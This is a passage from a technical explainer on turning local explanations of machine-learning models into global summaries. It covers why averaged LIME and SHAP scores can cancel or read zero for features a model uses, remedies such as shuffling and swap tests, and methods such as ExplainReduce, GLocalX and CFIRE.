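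A narrower bandwidth reduces p. At a bandwidth of 0.5, flipped copies would carry 12% of the weight and the slope would be 0.76. But Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large bandwidths, because small ones require many more copies for a stable result and can shrink the weights or change their signs. Keeping s fixed in every copy removes the problem, but users would have to know in advance which feature to fix.

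They also found another kind of cancellation, which occurs without interactions. They explained a linear function of ten features at an input near the middle of evenly spread data. With four bins per feature, the weights were clearly different from zero, but with five bins they nearly all vanished. With five bins, the input lay in the middle bin, whose average equals the average of the other four, so the difference between the two averages was zero whatever the feature's coefficient.

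### Averaged SHAP values for features of GPT-2

The true effects in a real model are usually unknown, so it is hard to tell how much averaging distorts them. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) measured effects directly in GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019. They tested SHAP values, not LIME weights.

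The features in this study are the outputs of a sparse autoencoder rather than words. The autoencoder is a second neural network that translates GPT-2's internal activity into 32,768 features, each meant to represent a recognisable pattern in the text. Most are inactive in any one sentence. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to use these features to tell positive sentences in film reviews from negative ones. It was right 76% of the time. Each feature's averaged score is the mean of its signed SHAP values for the probe's output over 2,000 sentences.

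One experiment measured a feature's effect by setting it to zero inside GPT-2 and recording how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. It covered 100 sentences, using the 20 features with the largest local scores in each sentence and the 20 with the largest averaged scores. The scores were then rank-correlated with the measured effects, using absolute values to test importance and signed values to test direction. A repeat of the experiment used a small neural network as the probe.

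These are the average correlations among features that were active in the sentence:

| | Local score | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, importance | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Linear probe, direction | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Neural network probe, importance | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Neural network probe, direction | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Averaging the local scores did not make them a worse guide to a feature's importance. The difference was not statistically significant for the linear probe, and the averaged scores did better for the neural network. For the direction of a feature's effect, the averaged scores were worse with both probes, and with the linear probe the local scores did better in 88% of the sentences. But even the local scores were only a weak guide to direction, with a correlation of 0.144.

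Restricting the comparison to active features matters because including inactive ones rewards local scores for showing which features are active. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, and a feature with a high averaged score is often inactive in a particular sentence. When the researchers included inactive features, the linear probe's local scores seemed to track importance far better than its averaged scores, with a correlation of 0.414 compared with −0.269.

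Varying effects may explain less of the loss of direction than they seem to. For the linear probe, a feature's averaged SHAP value equals its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activity in the 2,000 sentences and its mean activity in 100 reference sentences. Both sets come from the same collection, so this difference should be small, and its sign is partly an accident of sampling. The averaged score can therefore have the wrong sign even though the probe gives the feature the same weight in every sentence. Cancellation alone should also bring the correlation close to zero, not to −0.311.

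Another test by Xie and Al-Moubayed supports this reading. They increased the activity of each of 116 features and averaged the effect on GPT-2 over many sentences. The linear probe's weights correlated with the direction of these effects at 0.410, while the averaged SHAP values correlated at −0.054. Like the averaged SHAP values, the weights give each feature a single number, so a global score can preserve direction if it measures something like a slope. Averages of unbinned LIME weights might therefore do better than averaged SHAP values, but Xie and Al-Moubayed did not test them, and their study covers only one small language model and one task.

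### When the average is the right answer

Averages still correctly answer questions about the average. If tomorrow is warmer everywhere, consumption will rise in half the buildings and fall by the same amount in the other half, so the total will stay the same. A signed mean of zero is therefore right for a power company planning total demand. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* similarly argues that if a feature is uncorrelated with the others, the plot correctly shows how the average prediction changes with that feature.

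The manager of one building needs the slope for that type of building instead. A company that wants to stop collecting temperature readings needs to know how much individual predictions depend on them, which the mean absolute weight indicates better. Molnar and colleagues therefore advise people to state the purpose of an explanation before choosing a method. On this view, the signed mean is accurate, but it is a mistake to read a zero as "temperature doesn't matter".

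This reply is sound only if the explained inputs represent the population in question. A company whose sample was 80% air-conditioned buildings would wrongly forecast a rise in total demand. The reply also doesn't justify cancellation inside a local fit, because a local weight is supposed to describe a single building. A weight of 0.11 is wrong for a building whose slope is 1, even if the average over all buildings is right.

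## Does a score near zero mean the model ignores the feature?

People who rank features by importance may be tempted to drop the ones at the bottom. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg) lists ten recent scientific studies that rank features by mean absolute SHAP value. One study, on wastewater treatment, kept the top four of 32 features for a closer look, and another, on physiological age, singled out 20 of 48. Scientists use these rankings more often to decide what to study next than to remove features, but in both cases they assume that a feature with a score near zero hardly affects f.

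A model can use a feature even when the feature's score is exactly zero and contains no sampling error. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling across inputs, but it doesn't help if every individual score is zero.

### A feature that the model uses but SHAP scores at zero

Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a counterexample with two features in which all the data lie on a ring. On the ring, f clearly changes with the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point.

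This is possible because SHAP evaluates f at points off the ring. The most widely used version of SHAP finds the expected output when only x₁ is known by keeping x₁ fixed and drawing x₂ from the whole dataset, whether or not the two values ever occur together. Many of these combinations fall in the hole of the ring or outside it. The data don't constrain f there, so its values can exactly offset the effect of x₁ at points on the ring.

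An invented grid with nine cells is small enough to check by hand. The table gives the value of f in each cell, and the data fall equally often in the four cells in bold:

| | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 2 | −3 | **0** | 3 |
| x₂ = 1 | **1** | 0 | **−1** |
| x₂ = 0 | −3 | **0** | 3 |

In the middle row, f is 1 when x₁ is 0 and −1 when x₁ is 2, so nobody could compute f from x₂ alone. Now take the input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The average output over the data is 0, and SHAP averages the effect of revealing x₁ over two orders:

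- **x₁ first:** The expected output moves from 0 to the average of the left-hand column. Half the data have x₂ = 1 and a quarter each have 0 and 2, so this average is ½·1 + ¼·(−3) + ¼·(−3) = −1. The change is −1.
- **x₁ second:** With x₂ = 1 already known, the expected output is 0, and revealing x₁ moves it to 1. The change is +1.

The two changes average to zero, and the same happens at the other three data cells. SHAP gives all the credit to x₂, with a value of +1 at one input and −1 at another, although x₂ is the same in both.

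Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a linear program to search for their functions, so the examples prove that the failure is possible but not that it is common in trained models. The failure matters more when a model's owner has a reason to hide something. In 2020, Slack and colleagues had already used SHAP's reliance on artificial inputs to make an unfair model look fair.

### When zero does mean that the feature can go

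The solution is to look at SHAP values beyond the data. The extended support, S*, is the set of all combinations of the values that the features take separately. On the grid it contains all nine cells, and for the ring it is the whole square around it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove the following for any feature i:

φᵢ(x) = 0 for every x in S* ⇔ f(a) = f(b) for all a and b in S* that differ only in feature i

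Here φᵢ(x) is the SHAP value of feature i at x. The right-hand side means that f can be computed without feature i, at least on the extended support. This is true exactly when the SHAP values of feature i are zero everywhere on S*.

With two features, the proof takes only a few lines. Let m(x₁) be the average of f over x₂ with x₁ fixed, n(x₂) the average over x₁ with x₂ fixed, and c the average output over the data. The SHAP value of x₁ is then

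φ₁ = ½ · (m(x₁) − c) + ½ · (f(x₁, x₂) − n(x₂))

If this is zero everywhere on S*, then f(x₁, x₂) = c + n(x₂) − m(x₁). Averaging both sides over x₂ gives m(x₁) = constant − m(x₁), so m(x₁) is the same for every x₁, and f depends only on x₂. The averaging step requires the equation to hold for every value of x₂ at a given x₁. On the grid, the data contain only one value of x₂ when x₁ is 0, so zeros at the data points aren't enough.

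The practical remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently, then compute and average the SHAP values on the shuffled table. Shuffling keeps each feature's values but removes the links between features, so the rows spread over the extended support. In a large shuffled version of the grid data, a quarter of the rows are in the corners, where the SHAP value of x₁ is −2 or +2. It is zero in every other cell, so its mean absolute value rises from 0 to 0.5, the same as for x₂.

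Scores are rarely exactly zero in practice, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a bound for small ones. Suppose f always lies between 0 and 1, there are d features, and feature i has a mean absolute SHAP value of at most ε on the shuffled distribution. Then some function g that doesn't use feature i satisfies

average of (f(x) − g(x))² over the shuffled distribution < d² · ε

A similar bound holds for Kernel SHAP, with an extra error term because Kernel SHAP uses a finite number of rows. Unusually, the bound doesn't require Kernel SHAP to approximate the true SHAP values well.

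The bound is useful only when the scores are very small. A function that always returns 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is uninformative unless it is below 0.25. With ten features, that requires a score below 0.0025, and guaranteeing a typical error below 0.1 requires a score of 0.0001 or less. The true error may be much smaller than the bound, but it is an average over shuffled rows. If realistic combinations make up only 1% of those rows, g could be badly wrong on all of them and still have a small average error.

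### What shuffling costs

Shuffling can produce rows that describe things that don't exist, such as retired children or people who finished high school before they were born (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*). A model isn't trained on such cases, so its outputs for them are extrapolations. Ordinary SHAP already queries f on unrealistic combinations, but the remedy also explains the outputs for them.

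*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examined the problem with simulated data, in which the true coefficients of ten features were known and two were correlated. It concluded that tools based on shuffling are misleading when the features are correlated and the model is flexible.

A score from shuffled data is therefore better evidence for dropping a feature than for keeping it. A score close enough to zero means that f hardly uses the feature on any combination of values, realistic or not, but a high score may come from f's behaviour on unrealistic combinations, such as a child who is retired.

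A feature can also have a high score and still be unnecessary. For example, a retrained network can replace one pixel with a neighbour that carries the same information. *MinShap* (2026) makes the general point that a feature can have a positive Shapley value while being redundant given the others. Borgonovo and colleagues measure only what a feature adds to the rest by replacing its values with ones that are plausible given the other features. That avoids most impossible inputs, but it doesn't measure how much f relies on the feature. A pixel with an exact duplicate would score zero, even if f used that pixel and ignored the duplicate.

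A simpler way to test only whether f uses a feature is to replace the feature's value in a real row with its value from another row and see whether f changes. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that the average squared change is zero if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature. On the grid, changing x₁ from 0 to 2 when x₂ is 1 is enough to show the dependence. The test needs two queries to f per row and alters only one value, though the altered row may still be unrealistic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods than SHAP exist for eliminating features, and present their remedy as a correction for people who already use SHAP.

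### How much of this applies to LIME

LIME also depends on artificial inputs. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that its default version for tables draws each feature independently, even if features are highly correlated in the training data. On the grid, this produces a misleading sign instead of a zero. If LIME treats each value as a category and the bandwidth is large, x₁ gets a weight of about −1.33 at the input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, because f averages −1 in the left-hand column and +0.33 in the other two. But among the real data in the row where x₂ = 1, f is higher when x₁ is 0 than when it is 2.

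Only one direction of the SHAP theorem holds for LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME gives a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any feature that f doesn't use. But a feature that f uses can also get a weight of zero at every input, as temperature does in the electricity example when the bandwidth is very large.

SHAP still gives temperature some of the credit there, because it reveals temperature after the type of building in half of its orders. LIME with a large bandwidth never holds the type of building fixed. Shuffling the columns can't fix this, since LIME already draws each feature's value independently. The guarantees for small scores therefore apply to SHAP and Kernel SHAP but not to LIME, so users of LIME need the swap test or another direct check.

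### Features that a sparse surrogate never selects

LIME's limit of K features per explanation can produce a zero even if the full regression would have found the right weight. Suppose K = 1, and LIME keeps the feature with the largest weight. Features A and B each have a weight of 1 on a different half of the data, and C has a weight of 0.9 everywhere:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the first half | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
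| Weight in the second half | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| True mean absolute weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score with K = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

C narrowly misses selection in every explanation, so its column of W is all zeros. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted features that explain many inputs to have higher scores, but here the only feature that matters for every input has the lowest score. Submodular pick doesn't reveal the problem, because one explanation from each half covers A and B, and this counts as full feature coverage when C has an importance of zero.

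More data wouldn't help, because every additional explanation would also leave out C. Raising K to 2 would help, because C would then enter every explanation and score 0.9. When a ranking changes this much after K increases by one, it suggests that the limit has affected the scores. For a global score, it is safer to fit the local models without feature selection, which the LIME package allows, and to shorten the list only after combining the weights.

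Even if only the sparse explanations are available, we can limit how important a missing feature could be. When LIME selects features by the size of their weights, an omitted feature can't have a larger weight than the smallest one kept. So if a feature is absent from every explanation, its mean absolute weight can't exceed the average of these smallest weights. In the example, this average is 1, so we can conclude almost nothing about C from its score of zero.

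Other settings can also remove an important feature, as changing from four bins to five did for a linear function. According to *Explaining the Explainer*, LIME's usual penalty on large weights probably makes zeros more likely.

### How many inputs to explain

A score of zero over 1,000 inputs also doesn't show what the score would be on other inputs. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) notes that, once a model is trained, the SHAP values of independent test inputs can be treated as independent draws from one distribution. Ordinary statistical methods therefore apply, but they don't show how much the scores would change if the model were retrained on other data.

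If a feature's local score is zero for all n randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that it is non-zero for at most about 3/n of the population. To have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group, we need to explain 59 inputs if the group makes up 5% of the data, 299 if it makes up 1%, and 2,995 if it makes up 0.1%. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) similarly warns that summaries fitted to a few inputs can miss interactions that appear only when a large part of the input space is observed.

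A run of zeros proves little under the SHAP bound. Suppose f lies between 0 and 1 and a feature has a SHAP value of zero in 1,000 random shuffled rows. Its mean absolute SHAP value could still be as high as 0.003, since no SHAP value of such a model exceeds 1 in size. With ten features, the bound on the squared error is 0.3, which is too large to be useful. The swap test gives a much tighter bound with the same number of rows. If 1,000 random swaps never change f, we can say with 95% confidence that swaps change it at most 0.3% of the time. Replacing f by its average over the feature's values then gives a squared error of at most 0.003 on real data, or a typical error of about 0.05.

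Confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP values are hardest to justify near zero, where people decide which features to drop. Standard methods require a derivative, and the absolute value has none at zero. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) therefore replaces the absolute value with a smooth approximation. The resulting intervals describe the true relationship in the data rather than a particular model f. The method also assumes that mixing features from different rows produces only inputs that could occur in the data, which is false for the ring.

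All of this assumes the local explanations are accurate. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many explained inputs an outsider would need to check that. In their setting, f is a yes-or-no classifier, and each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that should match f there. The outsider sees a random sample of inputs with their outputs and explanations, and estimates how many explanations have an error above a chosen threshold.

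Checking an explanation requires other sampled inputs in the same region, and a small region may contain none. The number of inputs needed therefore grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the data inside the smallest region. With far fewer, any checking method will fail at least a third of the time for some classifier and some set of explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that succeeds once the sample is large enough, and the sample size it needs also grows with 1/λ.

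Regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and f gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Suppose a linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere has a ball as its region. Either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is one input in 19,683 with ten features and one in 1.2 billion with 20.

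The result doesn't cover SHAP values, which have no region attached. It also assumes that the outsider can't choose new inputs for f. Most LIME users can, so they can measure the error in a region directly by generating as many inputs there as they like. Loan applicants who pool their decisions and explanations can't do this, and even a very large pool might not tell them whether the explanations are accurate.

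## Can a handful of the local models stand in for all of them?

Unlike a global importance score, a local surrogate makes predictions, so we can run it on any input, not only the one it explains. If one surrogate predicts f well for hundreds of inputs, it can replace their separate explanations, and a few such surrogates might replace the whole collection.

In the electricity example, selecting models by how well they predict can give a different result from submodular pick. Suppose each local model has the right slopes for its own type of building, and we accept errors of up to 0.2. A model from an air-conditioned building is accurate for every building of that type, but for only the tenth of electrically heated buildings where the temperature is near the middle of its scale. Its data coverage is 55%. Adding a model from a heated building raises this to 100%, so a method that maximises data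 coverage would select both. As before, the second explanation adds nothing to the score that submodular pick maximises.

### The loss matrix

Seppäläinen and colleagues call their selection procedure ExplainReduce. It runs every local model on every input and records the errors in a loss matrix L, where Lᵢⱼ is the error of local model i on input j. With 500 local models and 500 inputs, the matrix has 250,000 entries, but filling it takes little compute because the local models are simple and the procedure needs only one output of f per input.

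The user chooses a number of models, k, and an objective for the chosen set S. One option is to maximise data coverage, with ε as the largest acceptable error:

C(S) = (1/n) · (number of inputs j for which the smallest Lᵢⱼ in S is at most ε)

Another is to minimise the average loss when each input uses whichever chosen model fits it best:

L(S) = (1/n) · Σⱼ (smallest Lᵢⱼ in S)

The last option mixes the two. Here L₀ is a starting loss, before the procedure has chosen any model, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance:

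U(S) = λ · C(S) + (1 − λ) · (L₀ − L(S)) / L₀

Finding the best set is again NP-hard, so ExplainReduce, like submodular pick, selects greedily. An invented example with three models and four inputs shows how the objectives can disagree:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Model C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

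Suppose k = 2. The greedy algorithm starts with C, which has the lowest average loss. It then adds A, which lowers the average loss to 1.0, rather than B, which would lower it to 1.25. But the best pair is A and B, with an average loss of 0.25. The algorithm picks C first because C is mediocre on every input, while A and B each fail badly on half of them.

Maximising data coverage with a tolerance of 1 avoids this mistake. A covers inputs 1 and 2, B covers inputs 3 and 4, and C covers nothing, so the algorithm picks A and B. With a tolerance of 2, C covers all four inputs, so adding another model can't increase coverage, even though the average loss is still 2. The mixed objective also finds the best pair if the tolerance is 1, L₀ is 5 and λ is 0.5. A scores 0.5, B scores 0.475 and C scores 0.3, so the algorithm starts with A and adds B.

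### How close greedy selection comes

For data coverage, the greedy algorithm has the same guarantee as submodular pick, at least 63% of the best possible value, because gains diminish here too. Average loss is harder. Seppäläinen and colleagues originally wrote that they could give no such guarantee for it, but their revised paper proves one for the reduction in loss:

L₀ − L(greedy set) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · (L₀ − L(best set))

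In the example, the starting loss L₀ is 5, and greedy selection removes 4.0 of a possible 4.75, or 84%. This is well above the 75% of the best reduction guaranteed for two picks, yet the remaining loss is four times the lowest achievable. The guarantee also becomes weaker as the starting loss grows. It limits the final loss to 1.44 when L₀ is 5. If L₀ were 50, the algorithm would choose the same two models, but the limit would be 12.7.

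The greedy sets came closer to the best ones than these limits require. The researchers compared the two on four datasets, choosing five models from 100 LIME explanations, which allows 75 million possible sets. On average, greedy selection reached 97–99% of the best coverage. Its average loss was 25% to 108% above the minimum on the inputs used for selection, but only 1% to 20% above it on new inputs. Part of the exact solution's advantage probably came from fitting peculiarities of the inputs it was chosen on. No guarantee covers new inputs, so the researchers recommend checking the chosen models on separate data.

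### Five models against five hundred

The revised paper tests ExplainReduce on 12 datasets, including air-quality measurements, life expectancy by country, used-car prices, gas-turbine emissions, 133,766 small molecules and 266,421 simulated particle jets. The black-box models include random forests, neural networks, boosted models and support vector machines. The local models come from LIME, Kernel SHAP, SmoothGrad and SLISEMAP. SLISEMAP fits a local model to each real input without generating artificial inputs, and places inputs with similar local models close together on a map.

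The researchers usually started with 500 local models. On new inputs, about five selected models often predicted f as well as all 500, and sometimes better.

Five models can beat the 500 they came from because the full set gives a new input the local model of its nearest neighbour, which may fit that neighbour closely and little else. A selected model is already known to predict f for many inputs. If every input could use its best-fitting model, the full set could never do worse. The result therefore reflects the weakness of individual local models as much as the strength of the selection.

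Two further results suggest that the local models are highly redundant. Optimised selections were consistently better than random ones, but only slightly. The procedure also worked when the researchers fitted local models to only a random sample of the inputs, which avoids most of the computation needed to explain a whole dataset. Because of this redundancy, another five models with different weights might predict f equally well, so readers should be careful about interpreting the exact coefficients.

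ExplainReduce can recover the right coefficients when the data consist of a few linear pieces. In one test, the researchers generated four clusters of points, gave each cluster its own linear function, and trained a random forest on the data. ExplainReduce chose four SmoothGrad models whose coefficients were close to the true ones, and it matched most new points to the right model.

The particle-jet data have no known formula, but physical theory provides a partial check. A random forest predicted whether each jet came from a quark or a gluon, and ExplainReduce reduced 500 SLISEMAP models to four. According to theory, wider jets are more likely to come from gluons. Of the four, the model assigned to the most clear-cut jets of both kinds had large positive weights on two measures of width, which agrees with the theory.

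The method did less well in other cases, including with rule-based local explanations and on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, where a single linear model was a strong alternative.

### Which model applies to a new input?

ExplainReduce needs f's output for an input to find the model that fits that input best. When the output is unknown, Seppäläinen and colleagues give the new input the model assigned to the nearest known input.

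A description of f therefore needs both the chosen models and the rule that decides which one applies. When that rule is a distance over all the features, it is hard to interpret. In the electricity example, the two models have temperature slopes of +1 and −1, but neither includes the type of building, because each local fit held it fixed. A reader would learn that the effect of temperature reverses, but would have to examine the buildings assigned to each model to find out why. The distance can also select the wrong model, because it counts features that f ignores and depends on how the user scales the features.

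A set of local models can score well without explaining anything when its predictions depend only on which model each input is assigned to. Suppose f is a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, and the chosen set contains one model that always outputs 0 and another that always outputs 1. Every input has a model that fits it perfectly, so data coverage is 100% and the average loss is zero, yet neither model uses any feature. A new input gets its model from a known input, and the prediction is right whenever the two inputs have the same label, so fidelity could easily be high too.

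Real selections can come close to this. Far from a classifier's decision boundary, f hardly changes, so its local surrogates there are nearly flat. A useful check is to replace each chosen model with a constant and measure how much the fidelity falls. If it hardly falls, most of the fidelity comes from the assignment.

The researchers acknowledge that their selection ignores where the inputs lie, so inputs that share a model may be scattered across the data. They suggest combining the procedure with a map on which each model's inputs form a continuous area. Dividing the data by the values of a few features would instead give each model a readable condition.

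### Choosing models with a fixed radius

Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, instead give each local model a radius and treat it as valid within that distance of the input it explains. An input is covered if it lies within the radius of at least one chosen model. They define the fidelity of the whole set as that of its worst member, which they consider appropriate for medicine, where every patient needs a minimum standard of care.

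They then look for at most K models that cover as many inputs as possible, while each model agrees with f on at least a share φ of the inputs it covers. Instead of a greedy algorithm, they use integer programming, which can find the best set exactly. The program has yes-or-no variables for whether it selects model i, whether input j is covered, and whether model i covers input j. Calling the last of these zᵢⱼ, the fidelity requirement for model i is

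Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ − φ) · zᵢⱼ ≥ 0

where aᵢⱼ is 1 if the model agrees with f on input j and 0 if it doesn't. With φ = 0.9, each agreement adds 0.1 and each disagreement subtracts 0.9, so a model needs nine agreements to make up for one disagreement.

The published program lacks a constraint that sets zᵢⱼ to 1 for every input within the radius of a selected model. The solver could therefore set zᵢⱼ to 0 for inputs that the model gets wrong, and a poor model would then meet the requirement. Adding the constraint would fix this.

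Li and colleagues tested the method on two medical datasets, using a random forest as the black box and small decision trees as the local models. The first dataset contains records of 779 people, 548 of whom had Parkinson's disease or a similar condition. The second contains sensor readings from 14 people aged 66 to 86 as they lay in bed, sat up or got out.

On the Parkinson's data, the method covered more inputs than submodular pick or Anchors for every number of models tested. When the forest classified people into five groups (four patterns of disease progression and no disease), the selected models reached a fidelity of 90% but covered only 40–50% of the inputs. Decision trees fitted directly to the forest's outputs had a fidelity of about 70% over all the inputs. When the forest predicted only whether someone had the disease, the directly fitted trees were at least as good as the selected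 models in both fidelity and coverage.

The difference between 90% and 70% doesn't show that the local models are better where they apply. A global tree would average 70% if it were right on 90% of the covered half and 50% of the rest. A fair comparison would measure the local models and the tree on the same inputs.

The method works only for classification, and users have to choose the radii in advance. Seppäläinen and colleagues add that it can need tens of local models to meet its requirements, which is a lot for a person to read.

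### Merging local rules

If the local explanations are rules instead of linear models, each one includes the conditions under which it applies. For example, "if age is at least 40 and the job is office clerk, refuse the loan" applies to a 40-year-old clerk but not to a manager. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) starts with one such rule per input, produced by a method called LORE. LORE generates artificial neighbours of the input, fits a decision tree to f's outputs for them, and takes from the tree the rule that applies to the input.

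GLocalX then merges the rules step by step:

1. Treat each rule as a separate rule set, and find the two sets that overlap most in the inputs they cover.
2. Where rules from the two sets agree on the outcome, join them by loosening their conditions. "Age at least 50 and office clerk" and "age at least 40", both leading to refusal, become "age at least 40".
3. Where rules disagree, keep the one with higher fidelity and narrow the other.
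4. Accept the merged set if it does no worse on a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules. Otherwise, try the next most similar pair.
5. When no merge helps, keep only the rules with the highest fidelity.

If several of the final rules apply to a new input, GLocalX uses the most accurate one. If none applies, it predicts the most common class.

Narrowing a rule to remove a conflict can also remove cases where there was no conflict. In the paper's example, one rule refuses unemployed people aged 25 or over who ask for at least 10,000, and a weaker rule accepts managers aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. GLocalX narrows the second rule to managers aged 20 to 25 who ask for between 8,000 and 10,000. The second rule then no longer covers a 40-year-old manager who asks for 20,000, although the first rule never applied to managers. This happens because GLocalX trims each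 condition separately, whereas two rules overlap only on cases that meet all the conditions of both.

Setzu and colleagues compared GLocalX with decision trees fitted to the same black boxes. These are the fidelities for random forests, with the reported size of each explanation in brackets:

| Data | GLocalX | Tree with at most four levels | Full tree | All local rules, unmerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
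| Income (Adult) | 0.902 (10) | 0.935 (26) | 0.959 (926) | 0.876 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.870 (6) | 0.886 (30) | 0.906 (452) | 0.658 |
| German credit | 0.786 (2) | 0.796 (28) | 0.830 (76) | 0.766 |
| Italian tax fraud | 0.854 (26) | 0.836 (28) | 0.853 (976) | 0.794 |

Merging clearly helps, since on the COMPAS data six rules predicted the forest's output far better than the 1,515 local rules they came from. But the small trees, which use no local explanations, had higher fidelity on three of the four datasets. Their disadvantage in size may also be smaller than the listed sizes of 26 to 30 suggest. A tree with four levels of two-way splits has at most 16 leaves, and therefore at most 16 rules, so those sizes may include internal nodes.

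A short list of rules is at least easy to inspect, and the six published for COMPAS have visible problems. Three cover only people whom another rule with the same outcome already covers. One predicts that men under 45 with four or more previous offences will not reoffend. Yet according to the paper, the people covered by the rules for reoffending average 9.89 previous offences, compared with 2.75 for the other group. The printed outcomes may have been switched.

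GLocalX, as published, works only with rules, and the researchers tested it only on tabular data with two classes. In the revised ExplainReduce paper, Seppäläinen and colleagues compare the two methods directly, and GLocalX did better on at least one dataset, Telescope.

### Building rules from features that matter together

Rules can also come from local weights. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, use LIME weights or similar scores only to find out which features matter for each input, and then build rules from the data. Their method, developed in Bonn, handles each class separately:

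1. Take all the inputs that f assigns to the class, and mark a feature as important for an input if it has more than 1% of the total absolute weight in that input's explanation.
2. Find sets of features that are important together for at least 1% of these inputs.
3. For each set, draw the smallest box around the values of those features in the inputs that share it. If the box also contains inputs from other classes, use a decision tree to divide it into smaller ones.
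4. Greedily choose boxes until they cover as much of the class as possible. Each box is a rule, such as "income between 20,000 and 35,000 and debt between 5,000 and 12,000".

The second step keeps only closed sets, which are sets of features that can't gain another feature without losing some of their inputs. If income and debt are both important for 40 refused loans, and late payments are important for the same 40, the method discards the pair and keeps the set of three. This leaves fewer sets to search and produces narrower boxes. Because the method never averages a column of W, positive and negative weights can't cancel across inputs.

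Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 14 datasets, with 50 neural networks for each. They measured fidelity with the F1 score, which is high only if the rules are usually right and cover most inputs. On the seven two-class datasets, CFIRE's average F1 ranged from 0.75 to 0.96. An earlier method called CEGA, whose software limits sets to three features, scored between 0.09 and 0.57.

CFIRE also beat Anchors on 13 of the 14 datasets when both used the same number of rules. With no limit on rules, Anchors did better on eight datasets, but it used roughly two to five times as many rules as CFIRE. CFIRE failed to produce better-than-chance rules covering every class for 13 of the 700 networks, compared with 65 for unlimited Anchors. CFIRE was also usually much faster. For a spam-detection dataset with 57 features, extracting the rules took about three minutes with CFIRE and two hours with Anchors.

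The results were weaker with more than two classes, where F1 ranged from 0.41 to 0.91. On a wine dataset, the rules were right 85% of the time when they applied, but F1 was only 0.66 because many new wines fell outside every box. The boxes extend no further than the data used to draw them, which avoids claims about unfamiliar inputs but leaves gaps. CFIRE also works only for classification.

CFIRE's rules can also contradict each other. For a network that predicts whether someone will give blood, one rule predicts no if the person's total donated volume is between 250 and 4,250 units. Another predicts yes if the total is between 1,250 and 8,500 units and the last donation was one to four months ago. Someone who has donated 2,000 units in total, most recently three months ago, satisfies both. CFIRE then uses the rule that was more accurate on the original inputs. In *Improving Compactness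 and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026) identify such overlaps as a weakness of the method.

The choice of local explainer can greatly change the rules. Müller and colleagues ran CFIRE with LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path to the input. Only 120 of the 696 networks had an explainer that gave the best result on F1, precision, coverage and number of rules at once. For one blood-donation network, the LIME version uses the time since the last donation only in its rule for people who will donate, while the integrated gradients version uses it only in its rule for people who won't. Their F1 scores are 0.899 and 0.895, so fidelity gives no reason to prefer either account of that feature.

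## How are regions found in which one summary holds?

A small set of local models can show that temperature has two opposite effects without showing which buildings have which effect. A regional summary also shows where each effect applies. Some methods find the regions by grouping inputs with similar features or similar explanations. Others split the data on feature values, such as building type, and choose the splits that make a feature's local effects as similar as possible within each part.

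### Clustering the inputs

K-LIME, which the software company H2O introduced in 2017, takes the simplest approach. It divides the inputs into K clusters, usually with K-means, which assigns each input to the nearest of K centres. It then fits one linear model to f's outputs in each cluster. K is the number of clusters that gives the linear models the highest overall R².

*Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) criticises this use of K-means clustering. K-means can return different clusters from different starting points, and the boundaries between clusters are harder to describe than the simple ranges that people in business are used to. More importantly, the clustering does not use the model f.

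In the electricity example, suppose the data also recorded whether a building's street number is odd or even, which has no effect on f. If all features have the same scale and K is 2, K-means is no more likely to split the data by type of building than by street number. After a split by street number, each cluster contains both types of building, so each linear model gives temperature a slope of zero. Together the two models explain 20% of the variance of f, while a separate linear model for each type of building would explain all of it.

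### Clustering the explanations

Clustering the local explanations instead brings f into the grouping. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, proposed a method of this kind called Global Attribution Mapping:

1. Take the absolute values of each local explanation and divide them by their total, so that each feature has a share of the explanation.
2. Measure the distance between every two explanations by comparing how they rank the features.
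3. Pick K explanations at random as centres, and assign every other explanation to the nearest centre.
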